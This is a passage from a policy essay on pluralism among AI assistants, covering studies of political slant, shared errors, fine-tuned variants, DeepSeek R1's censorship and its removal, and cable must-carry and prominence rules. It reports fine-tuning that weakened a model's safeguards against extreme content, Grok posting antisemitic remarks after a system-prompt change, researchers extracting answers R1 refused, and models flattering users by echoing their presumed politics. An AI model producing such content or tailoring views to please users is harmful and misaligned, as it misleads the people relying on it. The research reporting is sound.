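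*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, so a user who trusted the majority would have missed many correct answers available elsewhere in the market. External pluralism helps such a user only if they can tell when a minority answer is right.

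In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, many of them specific to one of 12 countries, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and calculated the effective number of distinct claims per topic, which had risen over three years in most model families. GPT-5 scored highest, at 2,621, but the top 40 pages of a Google search contained at least 3,110.

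Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, so the search figure describes what is available more than what people encounter. The study also measured each model's range separately, which doesn't show how much the assistants differ from one another. Every assistant could make more claims than its predecessor while all of them made the same ones.

### Politicians and political questions

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence of difference. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using a simple request like one an ordinary user might make. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate how favourable the description was on a five-point scale. They then compared the ratings of figures associated with different causes, such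 as environmentalism or nationalisation.

American and Chinese models differed clearly. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive causes, and less favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one.

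Each model graded its own descriptions, so some of the apparent differences may come from differences in grading. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, so their data do not fully support the title of their paper. A model can reflect the country and language its developer works in without reflecting what the developer believes.

In a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Gemini as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted. The models came from eight companies, according to Stanford GSB, yet on 18 of the 30 questions people saw nearly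 all the answers as left-leaning. On other questions, people's ratings varied more between models. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives the example of whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, where people rated Qwen's answer as left-slanted, Gemini's as neutral and Amazon Nova's as right-slanted.

These ratings measure distance from what Americans consider neutral, and a Danish panel might rate the same answers differently. Buyl and colleagues found that Gemini was among the most progressive models when describing politicians, whereas in these ratings it was the most neutral when answering policy questions. The Gemini versions tested also differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results came from the task. A regulator should therefore not infer a company's general political line from one test.

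*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models whose weights companies keep private scored as markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. But when asked to classify news articles, the models shared a tendency to label neutral articles as left-leaning.

### Why both results can be right

Two models can write almost identical copy for an iPhone case and still describe a Hong Kong activist differently. This political difference would barely affect a comparison of embeddings, but it shows up in the ratings of politicians, which don't measure what the two descriptions have in common.

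To compare countries and languages, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average rating for each cause, which removes any lean that all the models share. The American user ratings include this shared lean, which was large. The two studies are therefore compatible if models vary around a shared centre that most Americans see as left of their own. The shared lean matters most for opinion power because it does not cancel out across the market.

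The evidence that assistants are alike is also more recent. In 2026 Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test of time metaphors, Kirsten and colleagues found leading models to be narrow, and the Colombian study again found shared mistakes. The comparison of politicians used models from 2024, and the user ratings date from 2025. Only one of the political tests, by Sakhawat and colleagues, is from 2026. Companies have replaced their models several times since 2024, so the older rankings are a poor guide to how each current assistant leans.

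### Causes of convergence

Several of the steps that produce an answer might make rival models alike. Each possible cause needs a different kind of evidence, and companies keep most of the relevant details private.

**Overlapping training text.** Developers collect text from much of the same public internet. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that this text mostly reflects a Western, English-speaking majority, whose outlook becomes the default of any model trained on it. It adds that later training adjusts a model's answers but not its underlying knowledge. The paper is a legal essay and reports no measurements of its own.

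The book reviews give a reason to doubt that narrow training text is the whole explanation. Majer and colleagues searched a large collection of web pages used to train OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and estimated that the collection contained about 150,000 reviews from Goodreads alone. OLMo had therefore learned from a wide range of reviews, yet its own fell into about two of the five groups. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) suggest that this happens because a model learns to predict likely continuations, which favours common ways of writing and thinking over rare ones. If so, two companies could train on quite different pages and still get similar answers, provided the most common views were the same in both.

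Kim and colleagues tried to separate the possible influences statistically. Across their 71 models, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Models from different companies may therefore become more alike as they improve. Shared training text could explain this, but so could exam questions with wrong options that any capable model is likely to choose. Training otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text would test whether shared text is the cause.

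**Similar preference training.** Researchers can isolate the effect of preference training by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Wright and colleagues cite Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), who found that this training reduces the diversity of a model's concepts, and Sourati and colleagues cite similar evidence on style. Some of this loss of diversity is only apparent, as the previous section explained.

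Jiang and colleagues found a likely reason why a single model's answers become narrow. Developers often train models using an automatic scoring system, called a reward model, in place of human judges. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared their ratings with the scores of such systems. The two matched less well when people disagreed or thought several answers were about equally good. Training on these scores can teach a model to prefer one answer where the public would accept several. For rival models to narrow to the same answers, their developers must also use similar judges and guidelines, and there is much less evidence about that.

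Training on other models' answers may make competing assistants more alike. A developer can use a stronger model's answers as examples for its own, and also picks up AI-written text when it collects web pages. Sourati and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on AI-written text produced less varied language. The best hint that this affects rivals comes from two models in Kim and colleagues' data, one from Google and one from the company Writer. On the questions both got wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Overlapping web pages alone probably wouldn't produce such a close match. A shared model or shared training examples might, but only the companies could confirm it.

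Wright and colleagues tested the same models with and without retrieval. Retrieval widened the range of claims each model made, raising the effective number of claims per topic by about 650, from about 940. The increase was larger for countries whose search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). But all the models drew on the same 20 Google results for each topic, and the study did not measure whether retrieval made their answers more alike. Stucke's worry that one company's search ranking could limit every assistant is therefore still untested. A researcher could test it by giving two models the same results, then results from separate search engines, and comparing how often their answers agree in each case.

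### Grok and its owner

An owner who dislikes the views a model expresses can try to change them. Grok is the best test of whether this works, because Elon Musk, who controls xAI, publicly complained about its answers and had them changed.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In early July the company added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction.

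The New York Times measured the effect of that summer's changes by putting 41 political questions to different versions of Grok. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. The newspaper also reported that on 10 July Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

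An owner can evidently change a particular answer overnight, far faster than Sinclair could change the coverage of the stations it bought. Changing an assistant's general outlook seems much harder. When Hall and his colleagues repeated their survey with models released by late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok the most left-slanted of the major models, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. This is consistent with the newspaper's result, which compared Grok with its earlier versions, not with its rivals. The survey may also have tested Grok without the public product's system prompt, in which case it would have missed the part xAI changed most easily.

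The overnight change is the more worrying result for pluralism law, because an owner who wants to influence an election may need to control only the answers about one candidate or scandal. Grok's failures came to light quickly because it replies to users publicly on X. An omission in a private chat would attract much less attention.

### Answers that change with the user

The same assistant can also give different views to different people. Buyl and colleagues found that a model's description of a politician varied with the language of the question. Descriptions in English, French and Spanish were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and the European Union, while those in Russian were more critical of the West. In a country with a large Russian-speaking minority, such as Latvia, neighbours who use the same assistant in different languages could therefore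 read different accounts of the same leader.

Wright and colleagues compared models' English answers about particular countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries tested, and the local-language articles more for none.

There is less good evidence on how answers change with a user's stated politics. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) cites research showing that commercial models can adapt to what a user says or to a role they are asked to play. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies of imaginary users and found that larger models tended to repeat the political views such a user would probably hold. Those models are now out of date, and developers have since worked to reduce this flattery, so the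 size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain.

When models do adapt their answers, they may do so crudely. Sourati and colleagues describe studies in which a model told to answer as a member of a group gave only the group's average view or a stereotype of it. In the book review study, assigning each request a different imaginary author increased the range of the small GPT-4.1 model from 1.7 groups to 2.5 and that of Gemini from 1.4 to 1.6, both still far below the human figure of 4.9. An assistant that tailors its answers to a conservative user may therefore give a simplified version of conservatism that leaves out the disagreements among conservatives.

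Users may prefer neutral answers to ones that flatter their politics. In Hall and colleagues' survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted. A short instruction to be neutral also reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans. Competing providers that respond to this demand may adopt the cautious default that Steiner's argument implies. But Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in the same answers, so a provider that wanted every user to find its assistant neutral would have to give different users different answers.

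## Whether fine-tuned variants of one model differ

A trade union, a newspaper or a church could adapt an existing model and offer an assistant with its own editorial line. If such variants differ as much as assistants from rival developers do, a market can have many voices even though only a few companies can afford to train a large model. A regulator could then worry less about concentration among those companies, and the German remedy of giving airtime to independent producers would have a workable equivalent for assistants. If variants differ only in tone, the six brands in the earlier example are closer to 2.1 voices than to 4.1.

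### Ways to make a variant

The methods range from writing a page of instructions to training the model for months. The costs below are rough estimates and depend heavily on the model's size.

| Method | What it changes most | What it mostly leaves alone | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tone, refusals, opinions on topics it mentions | Knowledge, and habits on other topics | Hours of staff time |
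| Restricted retrieval | Facts and cited sources | How the model weighs and words them | Hours for a list of websites, far more for a new archive |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Tone, refusals, stated opinions, framing | Most factual knowledge | Fifty to tens of thousands of examples |
| Preference training | Which of several possible answers the model favours | Most factual knowledge | Many rated answers or an automatic scorer, and more computing |
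| Continued training on new text | Knowledge, choice of facts, framing | Much of what the model learned at first | A large body of text, and usually new fine-tuning afterwards |

System prompts change a model's tone more reliably than its views. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to act as a character such as an economist who emphasises market efficiency. Its tone changed strongly, but its views on other subjects did not shift as coherently. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, compared AI-written comments on YouTube videos with more than 2 million human ones. In a preliminary test, two answers from one model were more alike than answers from two different models. Asking for comments on different aspects of a video brought the AI comments closer to the human range, and they came closest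 when models from several companies were also used. YouTube comments differ greatly from answers about public policy, but the result suggests that prompts alone cannot replace a variety of models.

Restricting the sources a model can search can be just as cheap. Companies that pay to use Perplexity's search model can choose which websites it searches, but the model still selects what to use from those pages and generates the wording.

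A small organisation can fine-tune a model on examples. Graham and colleagues used between 50 and 200 questions and answers for each variant, so writing and checking the examples probably cost more than the computing. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made political variants of small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. But university researchers cannot afford to retrain a model with nearly 700 billion parameters, according to *R1dacted* (2025).

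Preference training can produce effects that prompts cannot. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, a small Qwen model wrote several answers to each question, and a scoring program rewarded answers that covered more of a reference list of views, avoided repetition and kept to a set format. Before training, the model covered on average 16.6% of the listed views, or 27.2% when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it covered 46.7% without being asked. The test used the same kind of list as the training, which inflates the result, though the trained model also did well on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions.

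### Experiments that hold the base model fixed

Researchers have made political variants for several years. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng et al., 2023) continued the training of small models on partisan news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political quiz moved towards the politics of the new text, mostly by modest amounts. David Rozado fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models into RightWingGPT and later made a left-wing counterpart. *PoliTune* (2024) did much the same with freely available models, using posts from Truth Social and Reddit. All these projects used openly political text, so it is not very surprising that the variants became political.

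Graham and colleagues built harmless-looking training material from 200 questions about economics. They gave each question a free-market answer, a left-leaning answer and a balanced one, all factually defensible and in dry academic prose. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked the copies about subjects the training didn't cover, such as criminal justice, the environment and medicine. The free-market copy had moved to the right on most of these subjects and the left-leaning copy to the left. Even preferences about holidays and food shifted. Answers to neutral control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

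Ordinary business material had nearly the same effect. Fifty pieces of workplace advice, written in the style of a human resources consultant who sees problems as structural, moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. Sixty-two answers on practical finance moved it about three quarters as far as the economics answers, in whichever direction they leaned. The balanced economics answers also left the model somewhat to the right of where it began. A bank or an employer could therefore create a politically slanted variant without meaning to, and would have no reason to test for it.

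An AI judge scored most of these answers, and its scores alone would be weak evidence, but the pattern was the same when the models simply had to choose between options A and B. It also appeared on OpinionQA's survey questions, where the original model's partisan score of 0.05 fell to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. A version of Google's Gemma 3 shifted in the same directions, but by less. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift and left a clear rightward shift on only two of ten subjects. Developers often mix data in this way, so commercial variants may differ less than the experimental ones.

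The researchers also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt instead of training on them. This produced most of the shift on economics but much less on other subjects, and very little there when the examples were free-market ones. An organisation that wants a model to keep a consistent outlook on subjects it has not thought to mention therefore gains a good deal from fine-tuning.

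Training a model on a cultural preference does not always change its politics. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two variants of a Qwen model, one trained to prefer coastal teams and the other southern teams. They answered nine political questions much alike, and neither became clearly liberal or conservative. Graham and colleagues did get political shifts from answers about music, but those answers conveyed a whole personality, such as a working-class conservative who loves country music. A team preference alone may give a model too little to generalise from, though nine questions could also have been too few to detect a small effect.

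Zhang and colleagues looked inside the models to see why opinions on different topics move together. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on one topic at a time and compared the activity of their neurons, the small units that make up the network. About 4.35% of neurons were involved in political answers on all six topics tested, including crime, immigration and the economy, while only about 0.65% were specific to one topic. When the researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers shifted to the right on all the topics. Freezing those neurons during training reduced the spillover between topics by only 20% on average.

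A group that trains an assistant to take its own line on immigration will therefore probably change the assistant's views on taxes too, which limits the kind of diversity that variants can add. If training mainly moves a model along a left-right axis it already contains, the assistant of a party with left-wing economics and conservative social views may drift towards consistently left-wing or right-wing views. Neither study tried to train a model with mixed views, but there is some evidence that models can hold them. A variant that Graham and colleagues trained on snobbish answers about classical music moved right on some social questions and left on the environment.

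Fine-tuning also appears to weaken a model's safeguards against extreme content. The free-market variant produced unsolicited extreme content in 28% of its answers to open questions, such as what it thought of a particular social group, while the original produced none. The variant was also more extreme on questions designed to draw out hard-left views, scoring 0.31 out of 1 compared with the original's 0.11, which a change of political outlook cannot explain. A newspaper that fine-tuned a model to reflect its free-market editorials could end up with an assistant that gives answers its editors would not publish.

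Accuracy is harder to judge because a developer who checks only maths can miss other harm from the training. Nearly all the variants scored within one percentage point of the original on school maths problems. But one of them, trained on 50 food supplement advertisements whose claims were all supported by research, became less likely to challenge users' dangerous delusions, and its score for this fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

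### Removing censorship from DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025. When asked about subjects such as Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, R1 often refuses to answer or gives a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government. Perplexity identified about 300 such subjects, collected 40,000 prompts and retrained R1 to answer them. It describes the retrained model, *R1 1776*, as unbiased, accurate and factual. Perplexity had people and AI judges check more than 1,000 examples, and found that the model reasoned as well as the original.

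Outside testers confirmed the change in refusals. *R1dacted* reports that R1 1776 refused none of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. But its answers seem less accurate than the original's. The researchers found a way to get answers out of the original R1, then asked two OpenAI models whether its answer or R1 1776's was more accurate for each of 600 prompts. One picked the original's answer 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that he had only signed.

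The comparison shows which answer the judges preferred, not how often either was wrong, and the researchers had an interest in their own method doing well. Their test of bias is weaker still, because it counted how often an OpenAI judge rated each model as closer to a third OpenAI model, which they treated as neutral. Even so, the errors suggest that training a model to discuss a subject does not guarantee that its answers will have much substance.

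Refusals are easy to add as well as to remove. The same researchers mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores hardly fell. It also began to censor sensitive subjects that were not in the examples.

Such behaviour can depend on the language and type of request. R1 censored nearly all of the 10,030 English prompts when they were translated into Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. It showed no censorship when asked to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects. A regulator that tested a variant only with direct questions in one language could therefore overestimate how different it is.

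Compressing a retrained model can also bring back refusals that the retraining had removed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered politically sensitive questions at full precision but refused many of them again once compressed to run more cheaply. Perplexity served customers the compressed version until April 2025. Operators can also add filters around a model. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it themselves, but the chatbot on its official website was much stricter.

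### Truth Social's search assistant

In August 2025, Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company, added Truth Search AI, a search assistant that runs on Perplexity's technology. Trump Media (2025) announced that the assistant would "exponentially increase the amount of information available" to users, and a Perplexity executive promised reliable answers with transparent citations. The announcement did not mention any limit on sources.

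Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared how Truth Social's tool and Perplexity's free public website answered the same seven questions. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Social's answers. The public website cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. It shared no sources with Truth Social's tool. Android Authority also found a much narrower range of sources on Truth Social. A Perplexity spokesman told the Washington Post that Truth Social had limited the websites its tool could use, then said that this was only probable, because Perplexity cannot see how its customers set up their products.

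The answers differed far less than the sources. Axios found the answers generally similar in most cases. *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025, Washington Post) describes answers stating that tariffs are a tax on Americans, that the 2020 election was not stolen and that violent crime in Washington had fallen. When asked to name the best president, the tool wrote that Barack Obama had the highest favourability among living presidents, and cited Fox News. The New Republic recounts a later test by the Bulwark, a political news site, in which the tool's answer was still that American businesses and consumers mainly bear the cost of tariffs.

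The model may have drawn these facts from Fox News's own reporting or from its training, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. Several of Axios's questions also had a plain factual answer, so agreement on them is not a failure of pluralism. A better test would use questions about values, such as whether protecting steelworkers' jobs is worth higher prices.

Truth Social's tool also shows how much the results of a source audit and an analysis of views can differ. Two equally used assistants that share no sources count as 2 voices in a source audit. If the views in their answers had a similarity of 0.9, they would count as about 1.05 voices in an analysis of views. The choice of sources still matters to users who click a link, because it takes them to Fox News rather than NPR, but few users do.

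### Partisan and religious assistants

Gab, a right-wing social network, offers an assistant called Arya. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Gab describes it as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". In 2026 the Washington Post asked Arya and other assistants political questions, limiting each answer to 30 words, and a reporter recorded which side's arguments appeared. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Arya gave only a left-leaning argument 50% of the time, only a right-leaning one 3%, and both 47%.

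Those figures put Arya between two mainstream assistants. OpenAI's gave only the left-leaning argument in 80% of answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%. The word limit probably made one-sided answers more common for all of them, and the scores depended on one reporter's idea of left and right. To find out how far Gab had moved its model, testers would need to put the same questions to the model underneath Arya, which may be well to the left of Arya. Still, users who chose Arya for a conservative view usually did not get one. The experiments show that a few hundred examples can shift a model across many subjects, so Gab may have used a weaker method, or its changes may not affect answers to the questions the newspaper asked.

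Religious assistants have an advantage over partisan ones, because a religion often has an agreed body of texts for the assistant to search. Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant built on existing Gemini and GPT models, retrieves passages from 28,000 church documents, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI*. A user who asks what the Church teaches about cremation wants what those documents contain. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes chatbots that similarly rely on passages retrieved from the Quran and Hadith. Most of the chatbots it covers follow Sunni thought, while one, WisQu, is explicitly Shia, so these assistants reproduce a division among believers that a general assistant might mention only briefly.

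Even with retrieval, the base model still interprets the texts. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* warns that such assistants often simplify complex traditions of interpretation. It also cites evidence that the older GPT-3 disproportionately associated Muslims with violence, a bias that could persist despite religious training. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs the company behind Magisterium AI, has said that fine-tuning did not work for its purposes and that it is training models from scratch to secure theological alignment. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) gives 2027 as the launch date for the company's next assistant, Ephrem. The company has a commercial interest in this account, but it has chosen to train its own models when it could have kept using other companies' models.

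### Whether fine-tuning reaches below the surface

Sanders's complaint touches on a wider dispute. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in the first stage of training, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If this is right, variants of one model have almost the same knowledge and abilities, and differ mostly in how they present their answers.

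*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) identifies three kinds of support for the hypothesis. Researchers have adapted models to difficult tasks with only a few examples, by changing only a few parameters, or with only a well-designed prompt. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving until a model has had extensive further training. The paper concludes that the two sides have partly been arguing about different things, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely.

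*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the idea by isolating the superficial part of what a fully trained assistant had learned and adding only that part to its base model. This made the base model safe and polite, but it still did worse than the assistant on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Later training had therefore also affected whether some of the assistant's answers were true.

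On questions of opinion, the hypothesis matters less for pluralism than it first seems to. A base model's training data already includes arguments for and against the tram line. If a variant learns only which of them to present, it has learned something superficial in Zhou and colleagues' sense, but a resident would still get a different case from it. The economics experiment fits this description fairly well. Training made the associations between opinions much stronger, but they seem to have been there already, since five examples in a prompt were enough to indicate which way training would move the model.

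The hypothesis is more troubling for questions of fact. Suppose a union and an employers' federation each fine-tune the same model. Their assistants may disagree about the tram and still rely on the same outdated estimate of its cost, because neither organisation thought to correct it. Unless their retrieval differed, neither assistant would be likely to catch the error. Rival models also share many mistakes, so the question is whether variants of one model share more. R1 1776 suggests that supplying new facts is harder than removing refusals, since Perplexity removed the refusals completely but the answers that replaced them were not always sound.

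A variant that differs from its base model can still depend on that model's developer. OpenAI runs GPT-4.1 on its own computers, screens the examples that customers submit for fine-tuning and decides how long the model stays available. An organisation that disagreed with OpenAI could keep its fine-tuned assistant only as long as OpenAI allowed it. R1 1776 is not subject to this kind of control, because anyone can download it and run it elsewhere. A regulator that wants variants to offset concentration among developers would therefore give more weight to those built on downloadable models.

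### The missing study

The existing experiments compare a few variants of one model, usually along one political line. They do not show whether the base model or the organisation that adapts it has more influence on the answers. Graham and colleagues did not test models that reason before they answer, as many current assistants do. A regulator deciding how to count variants would need a study that varies both the base model and the organisation.

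Researchers could take four base models from unrelated developers and recruit six organisations with real editorial lines, such as a union, a business newspaper, a church and a party whose views do not fit the usual left-right packages. Each organisation would adapt every model separately with a system prompt, its own retrieval sources and fine-tuning, which makes 72 variants. The researchers would also test the four originals and a copy of each fine-tuned on neutral material, since the balanced economics answers showed that even carefully neutral material can shift a model's answers.

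The questions should be contested ones that real users have asked, on subjects the organisations' material does not cover. If each of the 76 main models answered 100 questions in five wordings, 20 times per wording, the study would collect 760,000 answers, fewer than half as many as Wright and colleagues collected. People would classify the views in a sample of the answers. The researchers would use the three baselines described earlier to set the similarity scale.

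The most informative test would compare pairs of assistants that share a base model but come from different organisations, such as the union's and the newspaper's versions of Llama, with pairs that come from the same organisation but use different base models, such as the union's versions of Llama and Qwen. If the union's assistants resemble one another whatever model they run on, and differ from the newspaper's, a regulator could reasonably count organisations. If all the Llama variants resemble one another whoever adapted them, it should count models. The answer may well depend on the method, with the base model largely determining how a prompted assistant behaves and the organisation having more influence over a fine-tuned one.

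The researchers should score facts separately from opinions, by recording which relevant facts each answer leaves out and which mistakes variants share. They should also test the finished products, with any compression and filters in place. Whenever a developer updates a base model, they should repeat some of the questions, since an organisation might otherwise not notice that its assistant now expresses different views.

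## Carriage and prominence rules applied to assistants

A trade union's assistant adds little to public debate if phones never offer it. The same is true of a local paper's investigation if assistants never draw on it. American regulators faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when many households began to get their television through a single cable company. As Radsch and Schiffrin recount in *Exploring Must-Carry for News in the Platform Economy*, the first must-carry rules made cable companies carry local stations so that people would not lose access to them as cable grew.

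### How cable must-carry works

The present American rules come from a 1992 law. Its first step is a test that involves no judgement of a station's programmes. A full-power commercial station qualifies on every cable system in its own television market, roughly a city and the counties around it, as long as it delivers a good signal to the system.

The law then limits how many channels local stations can claim. According to Justia's *Cable Carriage of Broadcast Stations Under Federal Law*, an operator with 12 or fewer channels must carry three local commercial stations and one educational station. A larger operator must set aside a third of its channels for local commercial stations. If a 60-channel system has 25 qualifying commercial stations, the operator chooses which 20 to carry. Educational stations have a separate, smaller allocation.

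Every three years, each commercial station chooses between must-carry and retransmission consent. Under must-carry, the operator has to carry the station but pays nothing. Under retransmission consent, the operator needs the station's permission and often pays for it, but the station goes off the system if the two cannot agree on terms. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) treats a station that misses the deadline as having chosen must-carry.

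A station that shows popular football matches will normally bargain, because subscribers would complain if the operator dropped it, while a small station that broadcasts in Vietnamese will normally take the guarantee. The choice therefore protects the stations with the least bargaining power. The operator must also transmit a protected station's main programme in full. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1997 against the cable companies' free speech objections.

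### From carriage to prominence

Carriage matters less when a platform has room for every service. A smart television can hold hundreds of apps, but a channel on the ninth screen of the menu is hard to find. Radsch and Schiffrin describe this as a move from controlling access to controlling ranking.

A 2018 amendment to the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive added Article 7a, which allows member states to ensure "appropriate prominence" for services of general interest. The article is a single sentence and leaves each state to decide whether to act, which services count and what prominence means.

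Germany's Interstate Media Treaty requires the menus of smart televisions and similar devices to make public broadcasters easy to find, along with private channels that make a particular contribution to diversity of opinion. The regional media authorities choose the private channels for three years at a time, using criteria such as how much news and regional reporting each one offers.

Britain's Media Act 2024 gives the public service broadcasters' apps similar prominence on smart televisions. It also requires the provider of any voice assistant designated by the government to make sure that the assistant plays a licensed British radio station when a listener asks for it. The provider may not charge the station for this or put its own adverts over the programme.

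This is the existing carriage rule that comes closest to AI assistants. It works because the listener names the station, the regulator has a list of licensed stations, and the listener hears the programme unaltered. None of these conditions holds when a resident asks an assistant whether the city should build the tram line, because the resident doesn't name an outlet, news websites need no licence, and the assistant writes its own text. Legislators could extend the rule by requiring an assistant to consult an outlet, with the outlet's permission, whenever a user asks for its reporting by name. That would stop a provider from quietly excluding an outlet that criticises it, but it wouldn't help a resident who has never heard of the local paper.

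It is also unclear which existing duties cover assistants. The German treaty forbids search engines and social networks from discriminating against journalism without good reason, though its rules for them are milder than those for television platforms. Busch and Oster (2026), in *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Gutachten „Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt“*, advise the German media authorities to consider a separate legal category for AI-generated content. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, found a similar problem in EU law, which treated Copilot (inside Bing), Gemini (among Google's services) and ChatGPT (a separate product) differently, although all three do much the same job. ChatGPT search is now classed as a very large online search engine, which closes part of that gap.

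### Which assistants reach the user

On a phone, Apple or Google is in the cable operator's position, and the assistants are the channels. A phone has room for any number of assistant apps, so a plain must-carry rule would do little except stop an app store from excluding one. The scarce position is the default, the assistant that opens when the user holds down a button or speaks to the phone.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let users easily change the default search engine, browser or virtual assistant, and to show them a list of the main alternatives at first use. The list is compulsory only for services that the European Commission names when it designates a platform, and the first designations, in 2023, included no virtual assistants.

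Britain has come closer to putting assistants on such a list. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose rules on companies with "strategic market status", which it gave Google in search in October 2025. Proposals that the CMA (2026) published in September would require Google to ask users of Android phones and its Chrome browser to choose a search service, and to prompt them again every year. The list could include AI assistants that meet technical and security requirements. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that the screen would have 12 places, that Chrome users on computers and iPhones could not skip it, and that they would get a trial of at least a week. The CMA expects to make its final decision by the end of 2026.

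The trial may matter more than the list. Hunt Allcott and colleagues' *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025) reports a field experiment in which making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. When the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep it. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, had complained that the CMA's earlier proposals would do little to open up distribution, and that criticism would probably have been fair if the CMA had proposed a list without a trial.

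A choice screen also lists brands, not models, so several of the 12 places could go to products that run on Gemini.

Unlike cable must-carry, the British proposal would require any search provider on the screen to attribute publishers' content fairly. The CMA cannot impose its rules for publishers on ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI doesn't have strategic market status in Britain, but OpenAI would have to meet this condition to get a place on the screen. A regulator could attach other conditions in the same way, such as cooperation with a source audit.

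### Which sources assistants cite

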